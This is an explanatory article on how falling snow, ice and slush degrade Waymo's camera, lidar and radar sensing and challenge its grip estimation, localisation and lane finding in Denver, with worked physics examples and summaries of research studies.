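Falling snow weakens or scatters the light and radio waves that a self-driving car's sensors rely on, and ice or slush on a sensor's cover can block it altogether. Cameras, lidar and radar fail in different conditions, and Waymo's case for driving in snow depends heavily on that difference.

### Cameras

Falling snow scatters away some of the light heading for a camera and scatters daylight from elsewhere into the lens, so distant objects fade toward gray. *FogDrive* (2026) simulates the same effect in fog with a standard equation for the brightness I of each pixel:

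I = J·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze, d is the distance and β describes how strongly the air scatters light. As the distance grows, t shrinks toward zero and the pixel approaches the color of the haze. The equation fits fog better than snow because fog droplets are tiny and evenly spread, while a large flake close to the lens appears as a white blur that hides whatever is behind it.

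Snow on the lens cover is worse, since it affects near and far objects alike. Even when it melts, the water blurs the image, according to *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025). *RAF* (2026) sorted the 58 sequences in K-Radar, a public collection of driving recordings made in varied weather, by how clear the camera image was. The image was clear in 21 sequences, the weather hid part of it in 28, and snow, rain or fog hid all of it in nine. These proportions don't predict how often a Denver camera would fail, and K-Radar's cameras did not have Waymo's cleaning equipment.

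Lidar and radar can still locate a car or a pedestrian when the cameras can't, but neither can detect the color of a traffic light. A van with every forward camera blocked could find the intersection using its stored map and detect cross traffic with its other sensors, but it couldn't tell whether its light was green. The van therefore needs at least one clear forward camera.

### How much signal lidar loses

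The power P of the echo from a lidar pulse follows a simple relation, which Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, used to simulate rain, snow and fog:

P ∝ exp(−2αR) / R²

R is the distance to the object. Even in clear air, the echo weakens with the square of that distance. The exponential term is the additional loss from the weather, and α, the extinction coefficient, sets how quickly that loss builds up with distance. The 2 is there because the pulse crosses the snow twice, out and back.

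α can be calculated from the visibility in a weather report, which is the distance V at which a dark object fades into its background. Courcelle, Baril and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Importance of Quantifying Visibility for Autonomous Vehicles under Extreme Precipitation* that contrast falls exponentially with distance. If an observer loses sight of the object when 2% of the contrast is left, then exp(−αV) = 0.02, so α ≈ 3.9/V.

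For a car 100 meters away when visibility is 400 meters, α is 0.00975 per meter and the exponent is −1.95, so the lidar receives about 14% of the echo it would get in clear air. At a visibility of 200 meters, the exponent is −3.9 and the lidar receives only about 2%.

The table extends the calculation. Its last column shows how far away a lidar could detect an object in snow if its maximum range for that object in clear air were 300 meters, a figure chosen only as an example.

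| Visibility | Echo left at 50 m | Echo left at 100 m | Reach of the example lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 68% | 46% | 160 m |
| 400 m | 38% | 14% | 106 m |
| 200 m | 14% | 2% | 73 m |
| 100 m | 2% | 0.04% | 47 m |

The sensor's range shrinks much less than the strength of the echo, because nearer objects return far stronger echoes. Seventy-three meters is more than enough to stop from city speeds on dry asphalt, but it may not be enough on ice.

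*A Novel Piecewise Atmospheric Attenuation Model for Free Space Optical Links* (2026) puts visibility below 500 meters once snowfall exceeds the equivalent of 2 mm of water an hour, very roughly an inch of fresh snow. It also cites visibilities of 100 to 150 meters in northern Europe at 3 to 5 mm an hour. When Waymo introduced the sixth-generation sensors, it said they covered the surroundings up to 500 meters away "in a range of weather conditions". Lidar can't reach that far in heavy snow, because with visibility at 400 meters, the echo from an object 500 meters away would be less than 0.01% as strong as in clear air.

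These percentages are approximate. The constant 3.9 depends on the 2% threshold. *FogDrive* uses 5%, which lowers the constant to 3.0 and raises the two results for a car at 100 meters to 22% and 5%. Visibility also describes visible light, while lidar uses infrared, but this should matter little because snowflakes are much larger than either wavelength.

A bigger problem is that the relation treats snow as an even haze. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) explicitly makes that assumption for fog, where it is reasonable. Snow consists of separate flakes, so one pulse may pass between them almost untouched while the next hits one a few meters out. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) therefore places simulated flakes individually and weakens only the pulses that hit them. In real snow, the 14% is better read as an average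 over many pulses.

Wind makes the snow even more uneven. Courcelle and colleagues estimated the distance at which a lidar beam has a 50% chance of reaching an object without hitting a flake. It was about 40 meters in calm snowfall and 5 meters in a gust of snow on a campus in Quebec City. This measure differs from a weather station's visibility, so these distances can't be compared with the numbers in the table above. A passing truck can produce such a gust on an otherwise clear day by lifting powder off the road.

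Meltwater also interferes with lidar, because a thin film of water on the road reflects the pulse onward like a mirror, away from the sensor. Hahner and colleagues found that wet roads were the main reason lidar points were missing from road surfaces in their winter data. In Denver this could happen on a sunny afternoon, hours after the snow has stopped.

Ice on the lidar's cover is potentially the most serious fault. Jalopnik's *Chasing Winter Storms Will Be A Frigid Nightmare For Waymo* cites a study in which ice cut the data coming through a lidar lens by up to 99%. Falling snow mostly hides distant things, but an iced-over cover can also hide someone standing right in front of the van. Radar is then the best substitute for measuring distance, and a clear camera can help identify what the radar detects.

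### False echoes from nearby flakes

A snowflake can produce its own echo as well as weaken the real one. Suppose a laser beam spreads by 3 milliradians, so that it is 15 mm wide 5 meters away. A flake 5 mm across at that distance blocks about a ninth of the beam. If the flake is as reflective as a car 50 meters away, its echo will be more than ten times as strong as the car's, because the flake is ten times closer and echo strength falls with the square of distance. At 20 meters, the beam is 60 mm wide and the same flake's echo is only about 4% as strong as the car's, so false echoes cluster close to the sensor.

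If a snowflake 5 meters away returns a stronger echo than the car behind it, a lidar that keeps only the strongest echo will record the snowflake and miss the car with that pulse. Losing one pulse hardly matters, since a nearby car reflects hundreds. But heavy snow surrounds the van with false points and leaves gaps in the objects behind them.

Software can remove many of the false points. Points on a car lie close together, while flakes are scattered, so a filter can delete any point with too few neighbors. Distant objects also return widely spaced points, so the DROR filter searches a wider radius farther from the sensor. Another filter, DSOR, adjusts a statistical threshold with distance. According to Courcelle and colleagues, DSOR removes more snow than DROR but also deletes more real points. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) combines DSOR with a filter that targets weak echoes,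 and *LIORNet* (2026) trains a neural network to separate snow from real points.

Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Hard is Snow?* that a filter can't restore what the snow hid. A filter can also remove real objects, because a thin pole or a distant pedestrian may return only a few scattered points, which look a lot like snow. Waymo does not appear to have published how its own software separates flakes from solid objects, or how often it gets this wrong.

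### Radar

Car radars commonly use radio waves at around 77 GHz. Their wavelength is about 4 mm, thousands of times longer than that of lidar's infrared light. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) notes that particles in the air generally scatter radar less than lidar.

How much signal radar loses depends largely on how wet the snow is. A dry flake is ice and air, and ice absorbs hardly any energy at these frequencies because its molecules are locked in place. In liquid water, the molecules can turn with the radio wave, which converts some of the wave's energy to heat. Wet flakes also tend to stick together in larger clumps, which scatter more of the signal.

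*Secrecy Performance of Terahertz Wireless Links in Rain and Snow* (2020) calculated how much signal energy is lost to absorption and scattering between 100 and 500 GHz. Dry snow absorbed almost none, but in snow that was 25% liquid water, absorption caused more loss than scattering did. Dry snow still has some effect. *Sub-Terahertz Channel Performance under Snowfall* (2026) took measurements at 120 to 160 GHz and found that loss rose steadily with the snow's total water content, frozen or liquid. Both frequency ranges are above the usual band for car radar, so the exact losses don't apply to an Ojai, but the difference between ice and water does.

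Denver's snow tends to be dry powder in the coldest months and is often wet and heavy in autumn and spring. Radar should therefore work better there in January than in April.

*Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) reports that a film of water on the radar's cover can bend the beam, whereas a layer of ice has no effect. A radar might therefore keep working behind ice that would disable a camera, then perform worse while a heater melts the ice. A heated cover needs to shed the water as well as melt the ice.

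Radar's main weakness is its lack of detail. It can detect that something 40 meters ahead is moving at walking pace, but it captures the object's shape much more roughly than lidar does. Its signals can also bounce off several surfaces before they return, which makes objects appear where there are none. Radar is a good safeguard against collisions in a snowstorm, but it is hard to identify an object or predict what it will do next from radar data.

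### What the sixth-generation hardware adds

Waymo described the new sensors in February 2026, when it was about to begin driverless operation with them. The cameras use a 17-megapixel image sensor that Waymo says stays stable across a range of temperatures and picks out detail in deep shadow or direct glare. Waymo changed how the lidar illuminates a scene and processes the echoes, partly to help it penetrate bad weather and heavy road spray. The radar has new in-house algorithms for rain and snow. Waymo gave no measurements to show how large any of the weather improvements are.

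Physics limits how much better sensors can help in snow. More pixels help identify a small, distant object, but they can't replace light that never reached the lens. A camera that handles dim and bright areas well may get more detail from a washed-out image. Lidar software that detects fainter echoes also helps, though less in snow than in clear air. Doubling the example lidar's sensitivity would increase its range from 300 to about 424 meters in clear air, but only from 73 to 83 meters when visibility is 200 meters. Waymo says it builds "significant margins" into its sensors for bad weather, but heavy snow quickly uses up even a large margin.

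Keeping the sensor covers clean may therefore matter more than improving the sensors behind them. Waymo (2021) described water-repellent films, shaped airflow, pulsed air jets and wipers on the fifth-generation system. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* says that the newer system adds heating elements, and that its automated cleaning lets the car continue "without needing to pull over". *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, a reposted article, reports that Waymo fitted small mechanical wipers to the rooftop lidar and used more powerful heaters to defrost all the sensors.

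Heaters can stop frost from building up, but they are too slow to clear slush. Melting a millimeter of ice from an area the size of a playing card takes about 1.7 kilojoules, so a 30-watt heater would need around a minute, and longer in a cold wind. (The wattage is an illustration, as Waymo hasn't published its own.) When a truck throws slush over the van, a wiper or a jet of fluid has to clear it within a second or two. The fluid must stay liquid on a very cold night. The February post mentions only "integrated cleaning systems" and doesn't describe washers or say how much fluid the van carries.

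Waymo can also change the cleaning equipment to suit colder places, but it has not said whether the Denver vans differ from those in Phoenix. It has not published how long the system takes to clear a covered sensor either, and Denver's winter was warm and dry during testing, so there were few chances to observe this.

### Thirteen cameras instead of 29

The Ojai has 13 cameras, while the fifth-generation Jaguar has 29. Waymo says it removed sensors while "maintaining our safety-critical redundancies", meaning that another sensor can still take over when one fails. This is plausible in good weather, since one of the Ojai's 17-megapixel cameras can cover an area that would otherwise need two or three 5- or 8-megapixel cameras.

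Slush on a lens blocks the camera's view whatever its resolution. With 13 cameras instead of 29, each camera must cover more of the view on average, so the van loses more when one is blocked.

Extra cameras help less in snow because it can block several at once. Suppose two cameras cover the same view and each is blocked 10% of the time. If the blockages are unrelated, both cameras are blocked at once only 1% of the time. But if the same spray of slush hits both, the figure could be close to 10%. Cameras mounted side by side are exposed to much the same weather, so a radar is a better backup for a camera than another camera is, at least for detecting obstacles. Fewer cameras are also easier to heat and wipe.

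On balance, the lower camera count is not good evidence that the Ojai will do worse in snow. Its weak point is tasks that only cameras can do, especially reading traffic lights. Waymo has not published which of the 13 cameras overlap, or what the van does if it loses every camera facing a traffic light. Waymo says short-range lidars back up the cameras in the area close to the van, where the main concerns are people and opening car doors.

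### Independent measurements of detection in snow

Researchers outside Waymo have tested object detection in real snow, mostly with lidar alone and software that anyone can download. They usually report average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and lower when it raises more false alarms.

Much of this work uses the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions (CADC) dataset, recorded around Waterloo, Ontario, in 2018 and 2019. All 74 of its labeled sequences are snowy, so it offers no clear-weather baseline. Tang and colleagues matched each sequence with a clear recording by the same vehicle in the same period, on the same road where possible. They concluded that snow harms detection in two ways. It adds random noise that training cannot remove, and it makes scenes differ from the training data of a detector trained only on clear weather. Training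 on more snowy examples can fix the second problem.

*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) shows how much the training data matters. It trained detectors on different data, including KITTI, a widely used clear-weather collection from Germany, then tested them on CADC's snow data. Each range below covers four scores, and higher is better.

| Training data | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, clear weather only | 6.8–18.4 | 11.2–21.4 | 4.5–12.4 |
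| KITTI plus CADC | 32.6–45.8 | 27.4–37.8 | 30.1–39.4 |
| CADC only | 47.9–56.9 | 41.6–49.8 | 44.3–52.1 |

Snow probably accounts for only part of the gap. KITTI's lidar has 64 laser channels and CADC's has 32, so the detectors trained on KITTI were also tested on data from an unfamiliar sensor. This may be why adding KITTI to the snowy training data gave lower scores than using the snowy data alone. Still, detectors trained on clear scenes from nuScenes, which also used a 32-channel lidar, did no better, scoring between 5.9 and 16.4 for cars. For Waymo, this means the Ojai's software needs plenty of snowy examples from the Ojai's own sensors.

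More surprisingly, Yang and Bos found in October 2026 that five lidar detectors identified cars more reliably as the snowfall got heavier. They ran the detectors on CADC and on WADS-3D, a set of 4,100 labeled frames from Michigan's Upper Peninsula with 30,104 cars. Snowflakes made up 9% of the lidar points in a WADS-3D frame on average, and as much as 28%.

When Yang and Bos filtered out the falling snow, average precision rose by an average of 6.72% on WADS-3D and barely changed on CADC, where there was less snow in the air, so the flakes weren't helping detection. A likelier reason for the better detection in the snowiest frames is that the cars there returned more lidar points. Bare car paint can reflect a laser pulse away at an angle, while a coat of snow scatters it in all directions, including back to the sensor. Snow also makes the car slightly bigger, and some flakes close to a car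 may have been counted as part of it.

Yang and Bos tested only cars, so their result doesn't show that lidar works better in a blizzard. Pedestrians, whom they plan to study next, aren't usually covered in thick snow. The result does cast doubt on simple claims about how much detection worsens in snow. They cite an earlier study that found drops of up to 50% for vehicles, but it merged four datasets recorded with different lidars, so differences between the sensors may explain some of the drop.

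Snow can also affect how well a car locates itself. Courcelle and colleagues tested a program that tracks a car's position by matching successive lidar scans, and found it surprisingly robust in CADC's snowfall. On a street lined with buildings, its error stayed below 3% even though half the beams could not get past about 10 meters. On a more rural road, a passing truck threw up powder, and a quarter of the errors during that gust exceeded 10%. Central Denver's many buildings should help with matching, though snow piled along the curb changes the shape of the street.

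Combining radar with lidar improves results in bad weather, but many tests are easier than they look. According to *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, researchers often train and test on the same types of weather, so the tests don't show how a system would handle a kind of storm it had never encountered.

None of these studies tested Waymo's system, which combines three kinds of sensor and has trained on tens of thousands of snowy miles, so their scores probably underestimate its performance. Waymo could show how well its system performs by publishing detection rates for pedestrians and vehicles at different levels of snowfall, but it does not appear to have done so.

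### Obstructed sensors and hail

Frankie Zhu, a robotics engineer at the Colorado School of Mines who develops navigation systems for NASA, studies what happens when something covers a vehicle's sensors. Her team filled a lunar surface simulator with 132 tons of white dust almost as fine as flour, where they create dust storms to test self-driving vehicles. When dust obscures a lunar rover's sensors, the rover brakes abruptly to avoid a collision, according to Government Technology's *As Waymo Rolls in Denver, Colorado Lacks Oversight Agency*.

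Zhu compared this to the problem Waymo faces in a Denver snowstorm. "Was that a child? Or was that a snowflake?" she asked, and warned of "cascading impacts" on the rest of the system. A false point in the lidar data can register as an obstacle, and the van may brake for nothing. If the software has learned to ignore such points too readily, it may fail to brake for a person.

Her dust chamber only partly models a snowstorm, because dust doesn't melt, refreeze or turn to slush, and her rover lacks Waymo's heaters, wipers and mix of sensors. But Waymo's cars have responded to poor visibility much as she describes. The Denver Gazette reports that several pulled over in heavy San Francisco fog in 2023 and held up traffic. Stopping is still usually right when a car can't detect what is ahead.

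Zhu's warning is compatible with Waymo's claims about cleaning. Heaters and wipers reduce how often a sensor is blocked, but the van still needs a safe response for when they fail. Waymo's cars can also measure some of the problem as it develops. Waymo's *What’s in the forecast* explains that the cars use their own sensor data to estimate visibility, which determines α in the lidar equation.

Hail can also do damage that a wiper can't fix, such as cracking a lidar cover. Waymo has said that its fifth-generation system serves riders safely even in hail, but this concerns driving through a hailstorm and doesn't answer Lahijanian's question about damage to the roof sensors. A hailstone 4 cm across weighs about 30 grams and falls at around 25 meters per second, hitting with roughly the energy of a one-kilogram hammer dropped from one meter. A severe storm could damage several roof sensors at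 once on every van parked outside.

Colorado's large hail falls mostly in spring and summer, so it threatens the fleet less in winter. Waymo has not published how large a hailstone the Ojai's sensor covers can withstand.

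## How the software drives on slippery roads and covered lane markings

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-CEO, said in September 2025 that falling snow was less of a problem than how snow changes the roads. Even with clear sensors, the software must estimate the tires' grip and find the lane when snow covers the paint. In remarks quoted in Westword's *Buckle Up*, Mawakana said that people have a feel for such roads, while the Waymo Driver still needed more experience on them.

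### Why speed matters more than reaction time

The friction coefficient, μ, is the ratio of the greatest grip force between tire and road to the weight on the tire. A car braking as hard as its tires allow loses speed at a rate of μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Its braking distance d from a speed v is therefore:

d = v² / (2μg)

The car's weight doesn't appear in the formula because a heavier car is harder to stop but also presses its tires harder onto the road. The table applies the formula at 25 mph, or 11.2 meters per second, with typical round values for μ.

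| Surface | μ | Braking distance | With one second to react | Braking distance on a 5% downhill | Speed that gives a 9 m braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 0.7 | 9 m | 20 m | 10 m | 25 mph |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 32 m | 43 m | 42 m | 13 mph |
| Ice | 0.1 | 64 m | 75 m | 127 m | 9 mph |

On a downhill, gravity cancels part of the braking force, so μ in the formula becomes roughly μ minus the slope. A 5% slope adds little to the braking distance on a dry road but doubles it on ice. On a 10% slope with μ at 0.1, gravity cancels all of the braking force, so the car slides without slowing.

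A computer can react faster than a person, but that helps only a little on ice. Cutting a one-second reaction to zero saves 11 meters at 25 mph. Driving at 20 mph instead of 25 shortens the braking distance by 23 meters, because braking distance increases with the square of speed. If a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead on ice, a van going 25 mph will still hit them at about 21 mph, even if it brakes instantly. At 10 mph, it stops with almost half the distance to spare.

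Slowing early also helps when the sensors have a shorter range. A van going 25 mph on ice needs 75 meters to stop, slightly more than the 73-meter range of the example lidar in heavy snow.

Turning depends on the same grip. The highest speed at which a van can take a corner of radius r is √(μgr), which for a 10-meter radius is about 19 mph on a dry road and 7 mph on ice. At that speed, the tires have no grip left for braking, so the van has to slow down before the corner.

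The table's snow figure is somewhat cautious. *Road Grip Uncertainty Estimation Through Surface State Segmentation* (Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues, 2025) gives typical grip values of 0.82 for dry asphalt and 0.3 to 0.4 for snow, which would put braking distance on snow at 16 to 21 meters. Waymo hasn't published braking tests for the Ojai on any winter surface.

### Estimating grip from a distance

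Software can learn to estimate the grip of the road ahead from camera and lidar data. Cameras record the road's color and gloss, and lidar measures how strongly the surface reflects its pulses. *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* (2024) found that lidar reflections help estimate grip both alone and combined with camera images, which is encouraging for a vehicle that carries both sensors.

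Maanpää and colleagues later estimated the friction coefficient, μ, from camera images alone. They trained neural networks on data from 37 hours of driving in Finland, using an optical road sensor for the reference measurements. On test images from the same collection, the typical error in μ was 0.06 to 0.09, depending on the method. It rose to 0.09–0.14 on three separate drives on other days and roads.

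They consider an error of around 0.1 in the friction coefficient good enough for self-driving, and their reference sensor is only about that accurate. That tolerance seems too loose for the slipperiest roads. If the software estimates 0.8 where the true value is 0.7, an emergency stop from 25 mph takes one meter more than planned. If it estimates 0.2 on ice where the true value is 0.1, the stop takes 32 meters more. An average error across all kinds of road doesn't show this difference.

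Planning for the lowest grip that is reasonably likely is safer. Maanpää and colleagues tested five methods of setting a lower limit that the true grip should exceed 95% of the time. On a drive through rain-wet and slushy conditions, the true grip exceeded the limits from four standard methods only 68% to 83% of the time, so those limits were too high too often. It exceeded the limit from the fifth method, which they designed, 98% of the time on that drive, but only 89% of the time on a dark drive in falling snow.

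The new method first gives a probability to each of five surface types: dry, wet, snowy, icy and slushy. It then combines them:

p(g) = Σ P(c) · q(g | c)

Here P(c) is the probability of surface type c, and q(g | c) describes how often that surface has grip g. Suppose the software gives a dark patch an 80% chance of being wet asphalt and a 20% chance of being ice. The average grip looks adequate, but the lower limit falls within the range for ice, so a car using that limit would slow down. But the method's ranges were about five times as wide as those of the most confident method, so a car that relied on it would often slow down on roads with plenty of grip.

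Air temperature helps distinguish water from ice. A shiny dark patch is almost certainly water at 50°F but could be ice at 28°F. The road can be colder than the air, though, because it loses heat to a clear night sky, and a bridge also loses heat from underneath. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) combines weather forecasts with images from New York State's roadside cameras. It also reviews earlier studies that classified road surfaces from camera images with 87% to 96% accuracy.

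Other cars also give clues about how slippery the road is. If the car ahead slides past a stop line or drifts sideways in a turn, the road there is slippery, but if it only brakes early, the driver may just be cautious.

### Estimating grip from the wheels

A tire turns slightly slower than the car is moving under braking, and slightly faster under power. Slip is this difference as a share of the car's speed. A driven wheel with a rim speed of 10.5 meters per second on a car moving at 10 has a slip of 5%. Slip increases as the tire pushes harder against the road, until the tire reaches its limit and starts to slide.

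Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that maximum grip can generally be measured only when the tires are close to reaching it. A car cruising gently uses so little grip that its wheels turn almost the same way on snow as on asphalt. Some researchers, including Rajesh Rajamani of the University of Minnesota, have looked for small differences in how slip rises with force when the tires are well below that limit. Ojala notes that these measurements are noisy and sometimes misleading.

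Ice is easier than snow to detect from wheel slip during braking. A taxi might ordinarily brake at 0.2g, twice what its tires can manage on ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, so the wheels begin to slide at once. The same braking can't distinguish a μ of 0.4 from one of 0.8, because the tires grip at both. The software can also detect ice this way only once the taxi is already on it.

In *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) tested two machine-learning models that used signals such as wheel speeds and acceleration to classify the road as grippy or slippery while a car was cruising. The work, partly from the tire company Goodyear, used about 20 hours of data from dry or damp roads and 10 hours from snow or ice, collected with an electric, all-wheel-drive car on winter tires. The models identified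 92% and 89% of the snow and ice samples, and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the grippy ones as slippery.

Those scores are probably optimistic. Hariharan and colleagues left out wet roads, slush and changes from one surface to another, which are common in a Denver thaw. They also cut their recordings into overlapping pieces before dividing them between training and testing, so some of the test data may have also appeared in the training data. The system takes about three seconds to produce a stable result, during which a van at 25 mph travels 34 meters.

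Ojala's solution is to calculate the grip after the drive and share the result with other cars. His program, FrictionMap, first reconstructs the car's motion from the whole recording, so later measurements can correct earlier ones. It then keeps only the moments of high slip, when the tires were at their limit, and divides the horizontal force on each tire by its vertical load to get μ. Finally, it takes the five highest values from each 20-meter stretch and fits a smooth curve of grip along the route.

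FrictionMap's average error was 0.050, compared with 0.103 to 0.288 for eight methods that estimate grip during the drive. But the test was a simulation on flat ground, with deliberately harsh braking and steering to bring the tires to their limit. Ojala expects the program to do worse in normal driving. This is a particular problem for a robotaxi, since gentler driving gives it less information about grip. Some physical tests of related methods are very small. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) reported estimates within 5% to 10% of a force gauge's readings, but used a one-tenth-scale car on indoor tile and cardboard.

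### What Waymo says its software does

Waymo says its AI can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. Robert Chen, who leads Waymo's product work on weather, said its models also distinguish kinds of snow, such as wet and powdery. The company says the car also responds to what it "feels", which presumably includes wheel slip, and draws on the behavior of other road users. When the system detects less traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking.

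These are the right things to do, and would go beyond what many ordinary cars manage. Hariharan and colleagues note that today's automatic emergency brakes calculate as if the road were dry, to avoid false alarms. But Waymo has not published how often its software identifies a surface correctly, how far ahead it can do so, or how much the van slows in response. The distance matters most, because a van that identifies ice 80 meters ahead can slow down on good pavement, while one that relies on wheel slip has to slow down on the ice.

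Waymo also has little data on driving in snow. Chen told The Verge (article reposted as *Is Waymo ready for winter?*) that snowy conditions often make up less than 5% of the company's driving data, and the rarer kinds a fraction of one percent. Experts cited in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) say the problems with snow can be solved but will take more training data and time.

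### Sharing slippery spots across the fleet

Waymo's cars share the road conditions they measure with the other Waymo cars in the same city. Chen gave the example of a car that hits a slippery patch and sends the location to the others. The main weakness of measuring grip through the wheels is that a car has to drive over a slippery patch to detect it, but with sharing, only the first car has to do so. In Denver every public car is an Ojai, so one van's measurement should apply to another with less correction than between different makes, provided their tires are similar.

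The system works best with many cars. Fifty vans in Denver would be fewer than one per square mile of the service area, so a quiet side street could go hours without one passing. Human-driven cars could fill some of the gaps if their makers also shared data, as Ojala proposes, but Waymo has not announced such an arrangement in Denver.

Reports of ice also go out of date quickly in a city where snow melts by day and refreezes at night. Vans could slow down needlessly if a warning lasts too long, or reach ice without a warning if it expires too soon. Waymo hasn't said how long a warning lasts, or whether it makes other vans slow down, take another route or both.

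### Finding the lane under snow

Since the stored map already contains the lanes, a car on a snow-covered street only has to work out its own position to find them. In a common method, the computer predicts the car's position from its last known position, its wheel speeds and a gyroscope, which measures turning. It then takes a new lidar scan and shifts and rotates it until walls, poles and signs line up with the same objects in the map. The best match gives the car's position.

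Rajamani gave a similar explanation in MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis*, but noted that lidar works less well in falling snow. Radar could help in those conditions. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), a driving dataset for testing such methods, includes a program that matches radar scans to a map in much the same way.

*Boreas Road Trip* also shows that matching was harder on roads with few distinctive shapes nearby. In Denver, a lidar has less to match on a wide road past a park or a rail yard than on a downtown street. The test counted a position as correct if it was less than 3 meters off in each direction. That is close to a lane's width, so meeting that standard is not enough for driving in city traffic.

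Snow also changes some of the shapes. Mark Schmelzle, an engineer with the self-driving company May Mobility, pointed out that the edges of snowbanks shift over time, unlike those of buildings. He works on the company's vans in Eden Prairie, Minnesota, where they drove themselves about 60% of the time and a person on board drove the rest. He most often took over when the van had trouble determining its exact location, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?* (2026). May Mobility's system is different from Waymo's, but any car that relies on a map faces this difficulty. One remedy is to match only the upper parts of buildings and poles, which a snowbank can't hide.

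Snowbanks can also serve as landmarks. *UAV-based Intelligent Information Systems on Winter Road Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used lidar to estimate a road's width from the snowbanks on either side. *SnowyLane* (2025) detects the posts that mark the edges of rural roads and fits a smooth curve through them to locate the lane. Its 80,000 training images are synthetic, though, and city streets rarely have such posts.

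The map helps with traffic signs too. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said that a person can recognize a stop sign when only a third of it is showing, but a machine-learning system may fail to unless it has trained on partly hidden signs. If the sign is in the map, the van can stop at it even without recognizing it. A temporary sign at a construction site may not be in the map, so the van has to recognize it under the snow.

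### When following the map is wrong

After a snowstorm, the painted lane may be the wrong place to drive. Plows leave ridges of snow along the curb, so cars park farther out. If the cars on both sides of a street park half a meter farther from the curb, the space between them shrinks by a meter. Drivers move toward the middle and wear new tracks in the snow there.

In *Tracking the Invisible*, Yang and Bos (2026) argue that these tracks make stored maps unreliable because they move the center of the lane and change its width. Following the tracks helps because packed snow generally gives better traction than loose snow, and the sides of the tracks help hold the van in line through a bend. A van that keeps to the buried lane may have one wheel in a track and another in deep snow, which pulls it to one side.

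The tracks can be hard to detect. Yang and Bos trained a neural network on 951 labeled winter images and on flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies of them. They generated most of the labels automatically by projecting the path the car later drove onto the earlier image. The network found 21% of the track area with an ordinary color camera, 55% with a thermal camera, and 76% with both. A thermal camera can distinguish packed snow from loose snow by the heat it gives off.

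Waymo lists no thermal camera on the Ojai. That is less of a handicap than you might infer from the 21%, since the images came from especially difficult roads, some almost completely white. On a busy Denver street, traffic often wears tracks through the snow down to dark asphalt, which a color camera can easily distinguish from snow. Lidar can also measure the depth of a rut. Waymo will likely have the most difficulty on unplowed side streets with light traffic.

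Following tire tracks blindly would also be a mistake, because they may cross the center line, lead into a driveway or have turned to polished ice near a stop sign. A sensible system would use the map to determine which side of the road is legal and where the curb lies, then use the tracks and the surrounding traffic to choose a position within those bounds. Waymo includes roads with tire tracks among the winter conditions it has defined, but it has not explained what the van does when the tracks conflict with the map.

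### Black ice

Frances Zhu, a Colorado School of Mines researcher, told Westword in October 2025 that black ice would be one of the biggest winter challenges. The ice is thin and clear, so it takes on the color of the asphalt underneath, and Zhu called it "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Cars can detect wheel slip and slow down, but she expected them to react to ice rather than anticipate it as a person would, for example on a bridge or in the shade.

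Waymo's reply in that article covered only how it keeps the sensors clean. Chen answered more directly the same month, telling The Verge that the existing system had trained on icy roads and could handle black ice. He cited freezing weather in Austin the previous winter but gave no figures for how often the cars had driven on black ice there or how far they slid.

Zhu is right that a camera can easily mistake black ice for a wet road, but it seems more feasible for software to anticipate the ice than she suggests. A stored map can include every bridge, and a computer can calculate which stretches of street a building will shade at a given hour. A van could combine this with the temperature and any recent melting, and treat a wet-looking patch in a likely spot as ice. Waymo's claims are consistent with such a method, but it hasn't said it uses one.

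### Uneven plowing

Zhu also said that self-driving cars struggle on inconsistently plowed or partly covered roads because they have trouble detecting the subtle cues people use, such as curb edges and snowbanks. Jeremy Bos, who works in the same field at Michigan Technological University, considers self-driving cars safer than people in many circumstances, but told the Star Tribune that "the one thing they don't do is adapt to new situations".

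A patchy road is difficult even for a car that has located itself exactly. A van making an emergency stop from 25 mph needs 9 meters on a dry road, but if it reaches ice after 4 meters, it will slide about another 36. If only the wheels on one side are on ice, the wheels on the other side brake harder and the van tends to turn toward that side. Electronic stability control helps by braking individual wheels to keep the car pointing the right way, but it can't increase the road's grip. Rajamani expected Waymo's cars to have it, and US rules require it on new cars.

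Waymo has not directly answered Zhu's point about plowing. The closest it came was in March 2026, when spokesperson Sandy Karp told Westword that the company was still working on pickup and drop-off points around snowbanks and on aligning its operations with road maintenance and closures. Knowing which streets the city has plowed would help Waymo choose routes, but it wouldn't show how much ice the plows left behind.

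### Driving too cautiously

Zhu expected Waymo's cars to "err on the side of caution" when they met something unfamiliar, which could mean more of them pulled over at the roadside and many driving timidly in traffic. Rajamani also thought the cars might go slowly and maneuver more carefully on slippery roads, but he didn't present this as a fault. He also suspected that Waymo would suspend service if the weather got bad enough.

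A van on ice has to slow to about 9 mph to keep its dry-road braking distance, so driving slowly is justified. The danger comes from the difference in speed between the van and the cars behind it. On ice, a driver doing 25 mph needs about 23 meters, plus reaction distance, to slow down behind a van moving steadily at 10 mph, but 64 meters if the van is stopped in the lane. Driving slowly and steadily is much safer for the traffic behind than stopping in the road whenever the software is unsure.

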